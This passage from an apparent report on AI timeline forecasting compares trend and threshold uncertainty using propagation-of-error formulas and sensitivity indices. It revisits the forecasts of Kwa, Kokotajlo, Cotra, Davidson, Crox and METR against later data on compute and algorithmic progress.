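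The inputs were also very uncertain. Uncertainty about present uplift alone could put the date anywhere from late 2027 to 2030, and the required time horizon and revenue are guesses too. With errors that large, three unrelated methods would often disagree by a year or more even if none were biased. Their close agreement is therefore at least as likely to reflect one person's expectations as the accuracy of the methods. All three also use the same projections of compute and research progress, so an error in those projections would affect them all. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing the other results.

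### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's February 2026 model, which forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, also does without time horizons. It assumes that people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and that AI finishes its own share too quickly to hold anyone up. If AI does a share f of the work, then:

**uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)**

Kwa's starting share of 25% to 50% therefore corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. A share of 95% corresponds to Kokotajlo's 20x, and 99% to 100x.

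Kwa's model is closely related to Kokotajlo's. Rearranging the formula gives uplift − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f). On Kwa's S-shaped curve, that ratio doubles each time effective compute grows by a certain factor. If effective compute grows steadily, uplift minus one therefore doubles at a steady rate, as Kokotajlo assumes. In Kwa's model, algorithms initially improve 5-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so uplift minus one doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end of this range. The slower doubling and higher threshold in Kwa's model explain most of the gap between Kwa's forecast of 2032 and Kokotajlo's of 2028.

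In Kwa's model, growth then changes as research itself speeds up:

**yearly growth in efficiency ∝ (staff × uplift)^α × compute^ζ ÷ efficiency^β**

The exponent α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling the uplift makes algorithms improve only 7% to 27% faster. A higher β means further improvements become harder to find.

In the sensitivity analysis in METR's note, the date depends most on β and on the growth in effective compute needed to automate more work. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is 2034. The median would move into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than a 37-fold gain in effective compute. The relative importance of staff and compute has little effect, since both grow quickly. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it.

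That conclusion is too strong for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. The S-shaped curve is an assumption, and the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than it implies. Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but AI did too little of the research before 2025 for this to be useful. Kwa's overall view is less certain than the model's output.

Kwa hoped uplift estimates would narrow the forecast more than time horizons could. For example, if AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, uplift minus one rose from at most 0.25 to 0.6, doubling in no more than nine and a half months. That already makes very late dates unlikely. Lifland doubted that uplift would help so much, because forecasters had little evidence about its present level or whether it follows this kind of curve. He thought better data might change this in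 a year or two. Six months later, estimates of present uplift still ranged from 1.04x to 4x, which supports his doubt.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a much closer study of one company, Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 people at the company and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

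The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain.

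Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Even those who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low.

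METR's figure measures the pace of progress, and making staff twice as fast would not double that pace, because progress also depends on compute. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's part of the acceleration is a factor of 1.7. With Kwa's highest value of α, speeding up algorithmic progress that much would take an uplift of about 4.5x. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, AI's part would be about 1.3, and an uplift of roughly 2.2x would be enough. Kokotajlo's 2x was therefore either about right or much too low, depending on which of these two readings of the benchmark data is correct. If uplift was already 4.5x in November, his other two inputs give an Automated Coder in late 2027.

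### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. The November update focuses on a harder event, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November all the forecasters expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

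METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. In August even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
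| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

Staff-reported uplift gives the latest date in the table, although the forecasters note that uplift may grow faster than exponentially. The full model gives the earliest date, but that date moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May. The dates from these methods are further apart than those from the three methods in August. The methods are also no more independent, since most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

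## How to divide a forecast's spread between trend and threshold

The forecast date depended mostly on the threshold for time horizons and mostly on today's level for coding uplift. Those comparisons changed one input at a time, by amounts that seemed plausible. Comparing forecasts properly requires knowing how much of the spread in the dates comes from each source of uncertainty. For a steady trend, a short formula approximates each source's share.

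### The variance formula

Let D be the distance from today's level to the threshold in orders of magnitude, and g the yearly growth in the same units, so the time to arrival is T = D ÷ g. The forecaster is unsure of both D and g. Let sD and sg be their standard deviations, which measure the typical size of an error. The square of a standard deviation is the variance, which is useful here because the variances of independent errors add.

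Harry Ku derives the general rule in the National Bureau of Standards' *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas* (1965). If the errors are small, one can treat T as changing in a straight line near the central estimates. Each extra order of magnitude of distance then delays arrival by 1 ÷ g years, and each extra unit of growth brings it forward by D ÷ g² years. Multiplying these by the standard deviations, squaring and adding gives:

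**variance of T ≈ (sD ÷ g)² + (D × sg ÷ g²)²**

The threshold contributes the first term and the trend contributes the second. Dividing by T² gives a simpler version:

**(sT ÷ T)² ≈ (sD ÷ D)² + (sg ÷ g)²**

The shares therefore depend only on the relative errors. If the distance and the growth rate are each uncertain by 25%, each supplies half the variance. Two cases show what happens as the threshold gets closer:

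| | Distant threshold | Near threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distance D (orders of magnitude) | 12 ± 3 | 4 ± 3 |
| Growth g (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.5 ± 0.125 | 0.5 ± 0.125 |
| Time to arrival T | 24 years | 8 years |
| Contribution of the threshold | 6 years | 6 years |
| Contribution of the trend | 6 years | 2 years |
| Combined standard deviation | 8.5 years | 6.3 years |
| Threshold's share of the variance | 50% | 90% |

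An error in the growth rate accumulates over the whole forecast, which is 24 years for the farther threshold and 8 for the nearer one. An error in the threshold shifts the forecast date by the same number of years however far away the threshold is. At half an order of magnitude a year, an error of 3 orders of magnitude always shifts the date by 6 years.

These figures are invented but plausible. The medians of Cotra's six anchors, weighted as in the 2020 report, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, and the uncertainty within each anchor adds to that. Cotra's medium-horizon median was about 11 orders of magnitude above the compute used for AlphaStar. It is now 2.5 to 6 orders of magnitude above a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on how fast algorithms have improved. Forecasters who use this threshold have therefore moved roughly from the distant case to the near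 one.

The near case slightly overstates the threshold's share. If the distance is normally distributed, there is a 9% chance that AI has already passed the threshold. A forecaster who knows that the event hasn't happened should discard that part of the distribution, much as Cotra discarded thresholds that developers could already have afforded. Discarding it reduces the standard deviation of the distance to about 2.6 and the threshold's share to about 84%.

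Doubling the growth rate halves the number of years by which an error in the threshold shifts the forecast, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the threshold's share of the variance. If the uncertainty in growth stays at 25% of the growth rate, the trend's contribution in years also halves and the shares stay the same. If the uncertainty stays at 0.125 in absolute terms, the threshold's share in the distant case rises from 50% to 80%, so the forecast becomes narrower but more dependent on the threshold.

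Since D is the distance from today's level to the threshold, sD also includes any uncertainty about today's level. For coding uplift, a forecaster who attributed all of the first term to the threshold would look for the wrong evidence.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The variance formula assumes steady growth, but doublings may get easier, as the AI Futures Model allows. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

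**4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months**

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so all the doublings finish within 40 months, however many there are. The table gives the months to arrival for different thresholds and different rates of shortening:

| Doublings needed | Steady | 5% shorter each time | 10% shorter | 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 40 | 32 | 26 | 21 |
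| 20 | 80 | 51 | 35 | 26 |
| 40 | 160 | 70 | 39 | 27 |
| No limit | Never | 80 | 40 | 27 |

Moving the threshold from 10 doublings away to 40 raises it about a billionfold. This adds ten years to the forecast on the steady trend, but only 13 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because after ten doublings the next one takes only 1.4 months. The assumed shape of the trend then affects the forecast more than the threshold does. For a threshold 20 doublings away, changing the shortening from 10% to 5% adds 16 months, more than the billionfold increase in the threshold adds with 10% shortening.

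*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*, used a curve of this kind to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would get shorter, 45% that they would stay the same and 10% that they would get longer. His threshold was a time horizon of 10 years at an 80% success rate, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

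Starting from their 15-minute horizon and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the whole of that interval moves the date by 62 months if doublings are steady. If each doubling is 10% shorter, it moves the date by only 13 months. Their interval for the first doubling, 2.5 to 9 months, then matters much more. It moves the date by about 53 months, because it stretches or compresses the entire schedule. (These figures leave out the model's other adjustments, including the speedup from AI research.)

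In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist and *AI 2027*'s best-known critic, objects that the date when the curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. That happens after a time equal to the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shortens, which is 0.1 here. With a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

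That is a serious objection to assuming that the acceleration starts today, but a weaker one to acceleration in general. If doublings get easier because very long tasks need few new skills, they should start to get easier at some particular task length. Suppose that the first ten doublings take 4 months each and only later ones get shorter. All the doublings, including the later ones, then finish within about 80 months, and an AI that starts at a lower level has to make up the difference at 4 months per doubling. Today's level therefore matters again, although the exact threshold still makes little difference if it is far beyond the point where the acceleration starts.

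### Skewed distributions and mixtures of anchors

The variance formula treats early and late errors alike, but a shortfall in growth delays arrival more than an equal excess brings it forward. In the distant case, growth one standard deviation below the central estimate puts arrival 32 years away, and growth one standard deviation above puts it about 19 years away. This asymmetry makes the average arrival time about 1.5 years later than the central estimate of 24 years. Ku suggests comparing this bias with the standard deviation, and it is small next to the 8.5 years here. But the bias rises with the square of the uncertainty in growth, so it would be about 6 years if that uncertainty were 50%. If growth could be arbitrarily close to zero, the variance might not be finite.

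The split also depends on the units used for the threshold. Lifland's threshold has a median of 10 years, but if the distribution is lognormal, as he assumed, its mean is more than 10,000 years. A variance calculated in years would mostly reflect a few enormous thresholds. Measuring the threshold in doublings or orders of magnitude removes most of this problem, and the date formula requires those units anyway.

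The spread is harder to divide when the threshold is a mixture of anchors. Cotra gives no date for the 10% chance that all six anchors are too low, so one can calculate a variance only for the other 90%. The result depends heavily on the two extreme anchors, lifetime and evolution, which together have 15% of the weight but account for almost 60% of the variance between the anchors' medians. Removing them would hardly change the median forecast but would greatly reduce the threshold's share of the variance.

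Comparing percentiles, or the probability of arrival by a particular year, works better for such forecasts. A forecaster can fix the threshold, rerun the simulation and see how much the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles narrows.

### Errors that move together

The formula also assumes that an error in the distance has no connection with an error in the growth rate. If the two have a correlation of ρ, Ku's general rule adds a third term:

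**−2ρ × (sD ÷ g) × (D × sg ÷ g²)**

A correlation of −0.5 means that shorter distances tend to go with faster growth. In the distant case, this correlation raises the combined standard deviation from 8.5 years to 10.4, while a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 6.

D and g are likely to be negatively correlated when the threshold assumes the algorithms of an earlier year. For example, Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Suppose a training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and compute grows fivefold a year. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020 and continue to do so, the remaining distance is 5.6 orders of magnitude and effective compute crosses it in 4.8 years. If they improve tenfold a year over the same period, the distance is 2.5 orders of magnitude and effective compute crosses it in 1.5 years. The rate of algorithmic progress is a single unknown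 that affects both D and g. Attributing its effect on D to the threshold would be misleading, because the threshold is the same in both cases.

Errors in different parts of the distance can also be correlated. In a second method, Lifland and Jurkovic divide the path to a superhuman coder into several gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. They measure these gaps in months of progress and draw their sizes with a correlation of 0.7. They reason that if one gap is hard to cross, the others probably are too. With seven equally uncertain gaps, this correlation makes the standard deviation of the total about 2.3 times as large as it would be if the gaps were independent.

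Effective compute creates the opposite problem, because errors can cancel if forecasters use the same test of capability to measure it and to set the threshold. Suppose that by one test effective compute grows by 1 order of magnitude a year and the threshold is 4 away, while by another it grows by 0.5 a year and the threshold is 2 away. Both tests put arrival 4 years away, even though a forecaster who doesn't know which test is right is very unsure of D and g. Treating the errors in D and g as independent would wrongly produce a large spread in arrival times.

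Errors cancel in a similar way when the AI Futures Project converts task length into effective compute. If the forecasters overestimate the current growth rate of effective compute, they overestimate the distance to the threshold in the same proportion, so the forecast date stays the same as long as growth is steady. The errors do not cancel for a brain-based threshold, because tests of current AI do not help to set it.

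### Variance-based sensitivity indices

Full models have too many inputs for a formula like this, so analysts estimate each input's share by simulation. The usual measures are Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. To get an input's first-order index, the analyst fixes the input at one value and averages the model's dates over all the other inputs. The analyst repeats this for many values of the input and calculates how much the average date varies:

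**first-order index = variance of the average date ÷ total variance of the date**

This is the share of the variance that the input explains alone. The total-order index adds the input's interactions with the others.

With the near threshold and a lognormal distribution for growth, distance alone explains 85% of the variance and growth alone explains 9.5%. The remaining 5% or so comes from their interaction, because slow growth adds more years when the threshold is far away. The total-order indices, about 90% for distance and 15% for growth, add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

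METR's chart for Kwa's eight-parameter model roughly shows first-order effects, because it plots the median date against one input while drawing the others at random. Such a chart can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. Kwa notes that a median after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research.

These indices are also harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, because an index then no longer gives the percentage of variance that its input explains (*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, 2026). In the near case, with a correlation of −0.5 and the straight-line approximation, learning the distance would remove 94% of the variance. Learning the growth rate would remove 48%, because it would also give information about the distance. These figures add up to 142%, so they can't be shares of the total variance.

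*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) studies an alternative from game theory that divides the joint contribution among the inputs. With two inputs, each one's Shapley effect is the average of how much of the spread it explains when the forecaster learns it first and how much it adds when the forecaster learns it second. In the example, the distance gets 73% and growth gets 27%, compared with 90% and 10% when they were independent. The shares now add up to 100%, but they don't show whether an input matters in its own right or because of its correlation with another.

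All these measures also depend on how much uncertainty the forecaster includes. Lifland and Jurkovic originally fixed the shortening at exactly 10%, so its index would have been zero, although titotal considers it one of the most influential numbers in the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Jennifer Lin's related point about compute-based forecasts, that people who start with different beliefs about the brain may be largely unmoved by the model's calculations. If a forecaster is certain that the threshold is 10³⁰ FLOP, the threshold contributes nothing to the spread of their forecast. On a trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, they would still disagree by 20 years with someone certain that the threshold is 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

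## What tests and later revisions of the models show

The arithmetic shows how far an error in the trend or the threshold would move a date, but only old forecasts can show which errors forecasters make. Cotra's 2020 report is the most useful of these because six years of data now exist on the growth rates it assumed.

### What Cotra's stated uncertainty left out

Cotra gave the threshold a wide probability distribution but had prices, spending and algorithms each follow a single fixed path, so almost all of the stated spread of dates came from the threshold. About two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that the model was overconfident because inputs such as the halving time of compute prices should have been distributions too.

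Cotra's medium-horizon threshold was about 11 orders of magnitude away, with a standard deviation of at least 3.5, and effective compute grew by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. By the variance formula, uncertainty about the threshold alone gives the date a standard deviation of roughly 9 years. If Cotra had also treated the growth rate as uncertain by 25%, that uncertainty alone would have given a standard deviation of roughly 7 years and made up nearly 40% of the total variance.

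Cotra's report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, with slower progress for the lowest anchor. The reasoning was that researchers have less room to reduce compute if training already needs little of it. This is sensible, but it further narrows the gap between the dates for high and low thresholds.

Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified the growth rates as crucial. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed informally that such a complicated model could depend on just one or two inputs, and that its forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. But a formal analysis can only use the uncertainty that the forecaster puts in. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth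 was about 2.7 times as fast as Cotra assumed, so an analysis that varied the assumed rate by 25% would have fallen far short of the actual rate.

### Why 2050 now looks too late

In 2025 John Crox reviewed Davidson's model using growth rates that Epoch AI had since measured. Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten makes the same comparison for Cotra's report:

| Yearly growth | Cotra's report | Epoch AI's later estimates |
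|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the product, before rounding) | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

The text of Alexander's post gives 3.6-fold a year for Cotra's growth in effective compute, which must be a mistake. Cotra assumed that spending doubles every 2 years and prices halve every 2.5 years. Combined with algorithms improving by 30% a year, this gives 2.4-fold growth a year. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's similar inputs. Alexander may have copied the wrong figure, since 3.6 is Epoch AI's estimate for training compute alone.

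Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would cover that distance in 32 years, reaching AGI in 2052. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in less than 12 years, reaching AGI in 2032 or slightly earlier. Changing the threshold by three orders of magnitude moves the date by 8 years at the slower rate and 3 years at the faster one. The error in the trend, which moved the date by about 20 years, therefore mattered much more than a thousandfold error in the threshold would.

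Cotra's short- and long-horizon dates are at least 18 years apart, almost as much as the whole error in the trend, so the choice between horizon lengths matters more than Alexander claims. He says it makes little difference compared with that error, but it looks unimportant only because the weights happened to balance.

### Algorithms or compute

Alexander attributes the error mainly to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, and says Cotra came close on spending and prices. Cotra expected the largest training run in 2025 to cost $1 billion, at a price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4, which came out that year. Cotra's yearly rate for compute in the table was much too low, but it applied only from 2025, after the jump in spending that Cotra expected.

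The forecast for compute was right in 2025, though two errors may have cancelled. By 2022 Cotra thought that a dollar in 2025 would buy almost ten times as much compute as she had first assumed, but that a billion-dollar training run was less likely. The forecast for algorithms was already off by a factor of about 65 in 2025.

One can calculate the effect of each correction by starting from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and using Cotra's medium-horizon threshold of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The dates below don't account for the ceiling on spending, so the first is earlier than Cotra's.

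| Assumptions | Date |
|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rates | 2044 |
| Algorithms corrected to threefold a year since 2020 | 2032 |
| Compute corrected to 3.6-fold a year after 2025 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 2030 |
| Cotra's growth rates, threshold a thousand times lower | 2036 |

Algorithms matter most, as Alexander says, but faster growth in compute after 2025 also brings the date forward by eight years. That growth is still largely a projection, and money or chips could run short.

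Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress than the study of image classifiers had found. This adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in the rate, measured in orders of magnitude, and the rest came from the study's data. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and the study's task, matching a 2012 classifier called AlexNet, was an easy one.

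### Crox's two corrections

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. This leaves out half of what Crox did. He also lowered the threshold for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and he reports the effect of each change separately:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None (central inputs) | 2040 |
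| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date that Alexander cites is the average over Crox's scenarios after changing the growth rates and lowering the threshold. Crox attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates, but the lower threshold moves the date more regardless of the order of the changes. In Davidson's model, the threshold therefore contributed at least as much as the trend to the earlier date, and the evidence for changing the threshold was much weaker.

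Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. He estimated that those systems had about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude. The starting share has little effect on the threshold, since a guess of 1% gives 5 × 10³², only 2.5 times as high as a guess of 2.5% does. The size of the gap between 1% and 100% automation matters far more. In his conservative scenario, Crox widened it to eight orders of magnitude, and the threshold rose to about 10³⁵.

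Some of Crox's other inputs hardly affected the date. In Davidson's model, spending on computer chips grows by 19% a year once the world realises what AI can do. Raising that to 40% brought rapid automation forward by only about four months.

Crox's scenarios also include predictions that people can now check. In the aggressive scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026, which is plainly wrong. In the central one, AI can automate about 10% of AI research tasks at the end of 2025, and more than 20% at the end of 2026 and in mid-2027. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% to more than 26% during 2026, which suggests that the central scenario was too fast for 2025 and about right for 2026. However, the work Claude leads is only a loose guide to what AI could automate.

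Unlike Cotra, Davidson let the growth rates vary. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from running his model many times with random inputs, gives an 89% chance of full automation before 2100. Cotra's report gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by then.

### The threshold is still untested

All these judgments compare old forecasts with newer ones. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible because most current forecasts are earlier and the corrected model "matches the current vibes". Nobody can yet compare Cotra's date with the actual date, because the economy is not yet growing ten times as fast as before.

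Cotra's forecast of 2052 can still reasonably be called too late. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, that date would require a threshold of about 10⁵⁶ FLOP, a million billion times Cotra's figure for the whole of evolution. The date could be right only if growth slows sharply or if something other than compute is holding AI back.

With both growth rates corrected, effective compute reaches 10³² FLOP in about 2028, 10³⁵ in 2031 and 10³⁸ in 2034. All three dates are still in the future, so the record can't yet show which threshold is closest, or whether any is right.

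METR's measurements show that AI can do tasks that take people hours, which is, if anything, evidence for Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Alexander thinks the measurements have already ruled the anchor out, because AGI has not arrived, but this confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a more damaging objection to the threshold in a reader comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's threshold is supposed to assume the algorithms of 2020, but Cotra estimated how much worse engineers' designs are than nature's partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and Schneider-Joseph argues that they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

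If so, the choice of 2020 as the reference year is partly arbitrary, and it matters more when algorithms improve faster. Suppose the threshold really describes the algorithms of 2010. Ten years of progress would then lower it by about one order of magnitude at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, but by almost five at the corrected rate of threefold a year. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this, and it does seem to have gone unnoticed for more than five years.

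### Forecasters' growth rates in Cotra's model

Cotra's forecast would have been worse with other people's growth rates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered many forecasting questions about catastrophic risks. A few questions closely matched inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left the threshold unchanged.

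| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(The 2.5 years for spending allows for slower growth later in the century.)

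The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. It was about 2065 with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs and after 2100 with their most conservative. Slower growth in spending delayed the date most, followed by a slower fall in prices. Changes to the trends can therefore shift this model's median date by about 40 years with no change to the threshold.

The superforecasters underestimated the growth of training compute. Their figures imply that it grows about 12-fold in a decade, compared with about 250-fold for Cotra's figures and several hundred thousand-fold at Epoch AI's rate of 3.6-fold a year. By 2023 a training run had already cost more than they expected for the end of 2024. They did better on algorithms. They expected faster progress than Cotra did, though still slower than Epoch AI had found in past data, where the compute needed for a given performance halved every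 nine months.

The comparison is imperfect because only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question, and the questions differed from Cotra's inputs. For example, the tournament asked about the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The question about algorithms covered only image classification. Hadshar tried assuming slower algorithmic progress, as Cotra had done, and the results barely changed.

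The superforecasters' growth rates also explain only part of their disagreement with Cotra. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked them directly, defining the event as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year, their median answer was 3.75%. They may have thought that the threshold was much higher, that no amount of compute would be enough, or that the economy would respond slowly to very capable AI. Their answers were not entirely consistent, either, since they gave a lower chance, 3%, of the same growth by 2100.

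### The sensitivity of the AI Futures models

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model converts time horizons into effective compute. In the sensitivity analysis published with it, the date of the Automated Coder depends most on whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, but it is also very sensitive to the present doubling time and the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. How soon superintelligence follows depends mainly on other inputs, especially how fast AI gets better at choosing research directions as effective compute grows.

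METR's range for the Automated Coder runs from 2028 to 2049, and the late end comes from assuming steady doublings. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to steady doublings delays the date by only five years, from 2029 to 2034. How much one input matters depends on the others, because a high threshold or a slow pace delays the date much more when doublings are steady.

Kokotajlo also tried steady doublings at the faster pace seen since 2024, about one every four months, and got 2030, which removed four of the five years of delay. He was not sure that he should change only one input, because people who expect steady doublings may also interpret a given horizon differently, and so think an Automated Coder needs a different one.

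The earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, responded more strangely to its starting horizon. A Reddit user reduced this from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. At the model's initial pace of 4.5 months per doubling, these would take more than 13 years. Yet the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

The median did change, because the model used steady doublings in many of its runs. The peak came from the accelerating runs. An AI that can manage only nanoseconds of work clearly should not be about to replace programmers. The forecasters replied that they had implemented the acceleration crudely. Each doubling took 10% less time than the last from the start, so the extra doublings took almost no time when the model reached them. They said it would have been better to give the trend some chance of starting to accelerate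 after each doubling, but they had not had time to build this. They still defended the idea that doublings might eventually accelerate to an infinite horizon.

The forecasters also said that they had tried making the 10% uncertain, and that this seemed to make little difference. Their result can be consistent with titotal's view that the number is very influential. Changing the number moves the date in an individual run a great deal, but the distribution of dates was already wide, and adding runs with values above and below 10% may not widen it much.

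When the project replaced this model in December 2025, it explained why the new one gave a later date. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project broke the delay down roughly as follows:

| Reason for the later date | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
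| Research also needs compute for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | 1 year |

Even if a new threshold accounted for the whole of the last row, the trend would account for four of the five years. Little of the change came from new data. The old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find as software gets better, and a programming error had exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. The forecasters said these corrections changed their views more than anything they had observed since *AI 2027*.

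The results for Cotra's model and for this one both suggest that forecasters have been more wrong about trends than about thresholds. This is partly because errors in trends are easier to detect. A few years of data can show that a growth rate was wrong, but a wrong threshold can go unnoticed until AI reaches it.

### Whether forecasters fit their inputs to a date

With so many uncertain inputs, a forecaster could choose values that give a date that already seemed reasonable. A reader responding to Alexander's retrospective suggested that this had happened with Cotra's forecast, through ordinary motivated thinking rather than deceit. Social pressure might have largely settled the date in advance, the reader argued, so that if the assumed rate of algorithmic progress had been higher, some other input would have changed to compensate.

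Alexander looked into this and came to doubt it, because Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and the forecast would have been much too late even if Cotra had adjusted the study's rate up instead of down. At the study's unadjusted rate, effective compute grows by twelve orders of magnitude in 24 years, which gives 2044 instead of 2052. Cotra's own judgment therefore explains at most eight of the 20 years by which the forecast now seems late.

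Cotra's 2022 update brought the forecast date forward through several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the 2020 model could therefore have given an earlier date, mainly through a different choice of threshold. Cotra acknowledged that someone else could reasonably weight the anchors very differently, and no data ruled this out.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra says that the model's results in 2020 were close to her overall view because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to depart from them. She may have learned from the model, or she may have unconsciously adjusted it to match what she already believed. By contrast, the superforecasters in the tournament were answering separate questions about prices and spending, not choosing inputs for Cotra's model. When their answers were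 put into the model, it gave a probability for 2070 more than nine times their own.

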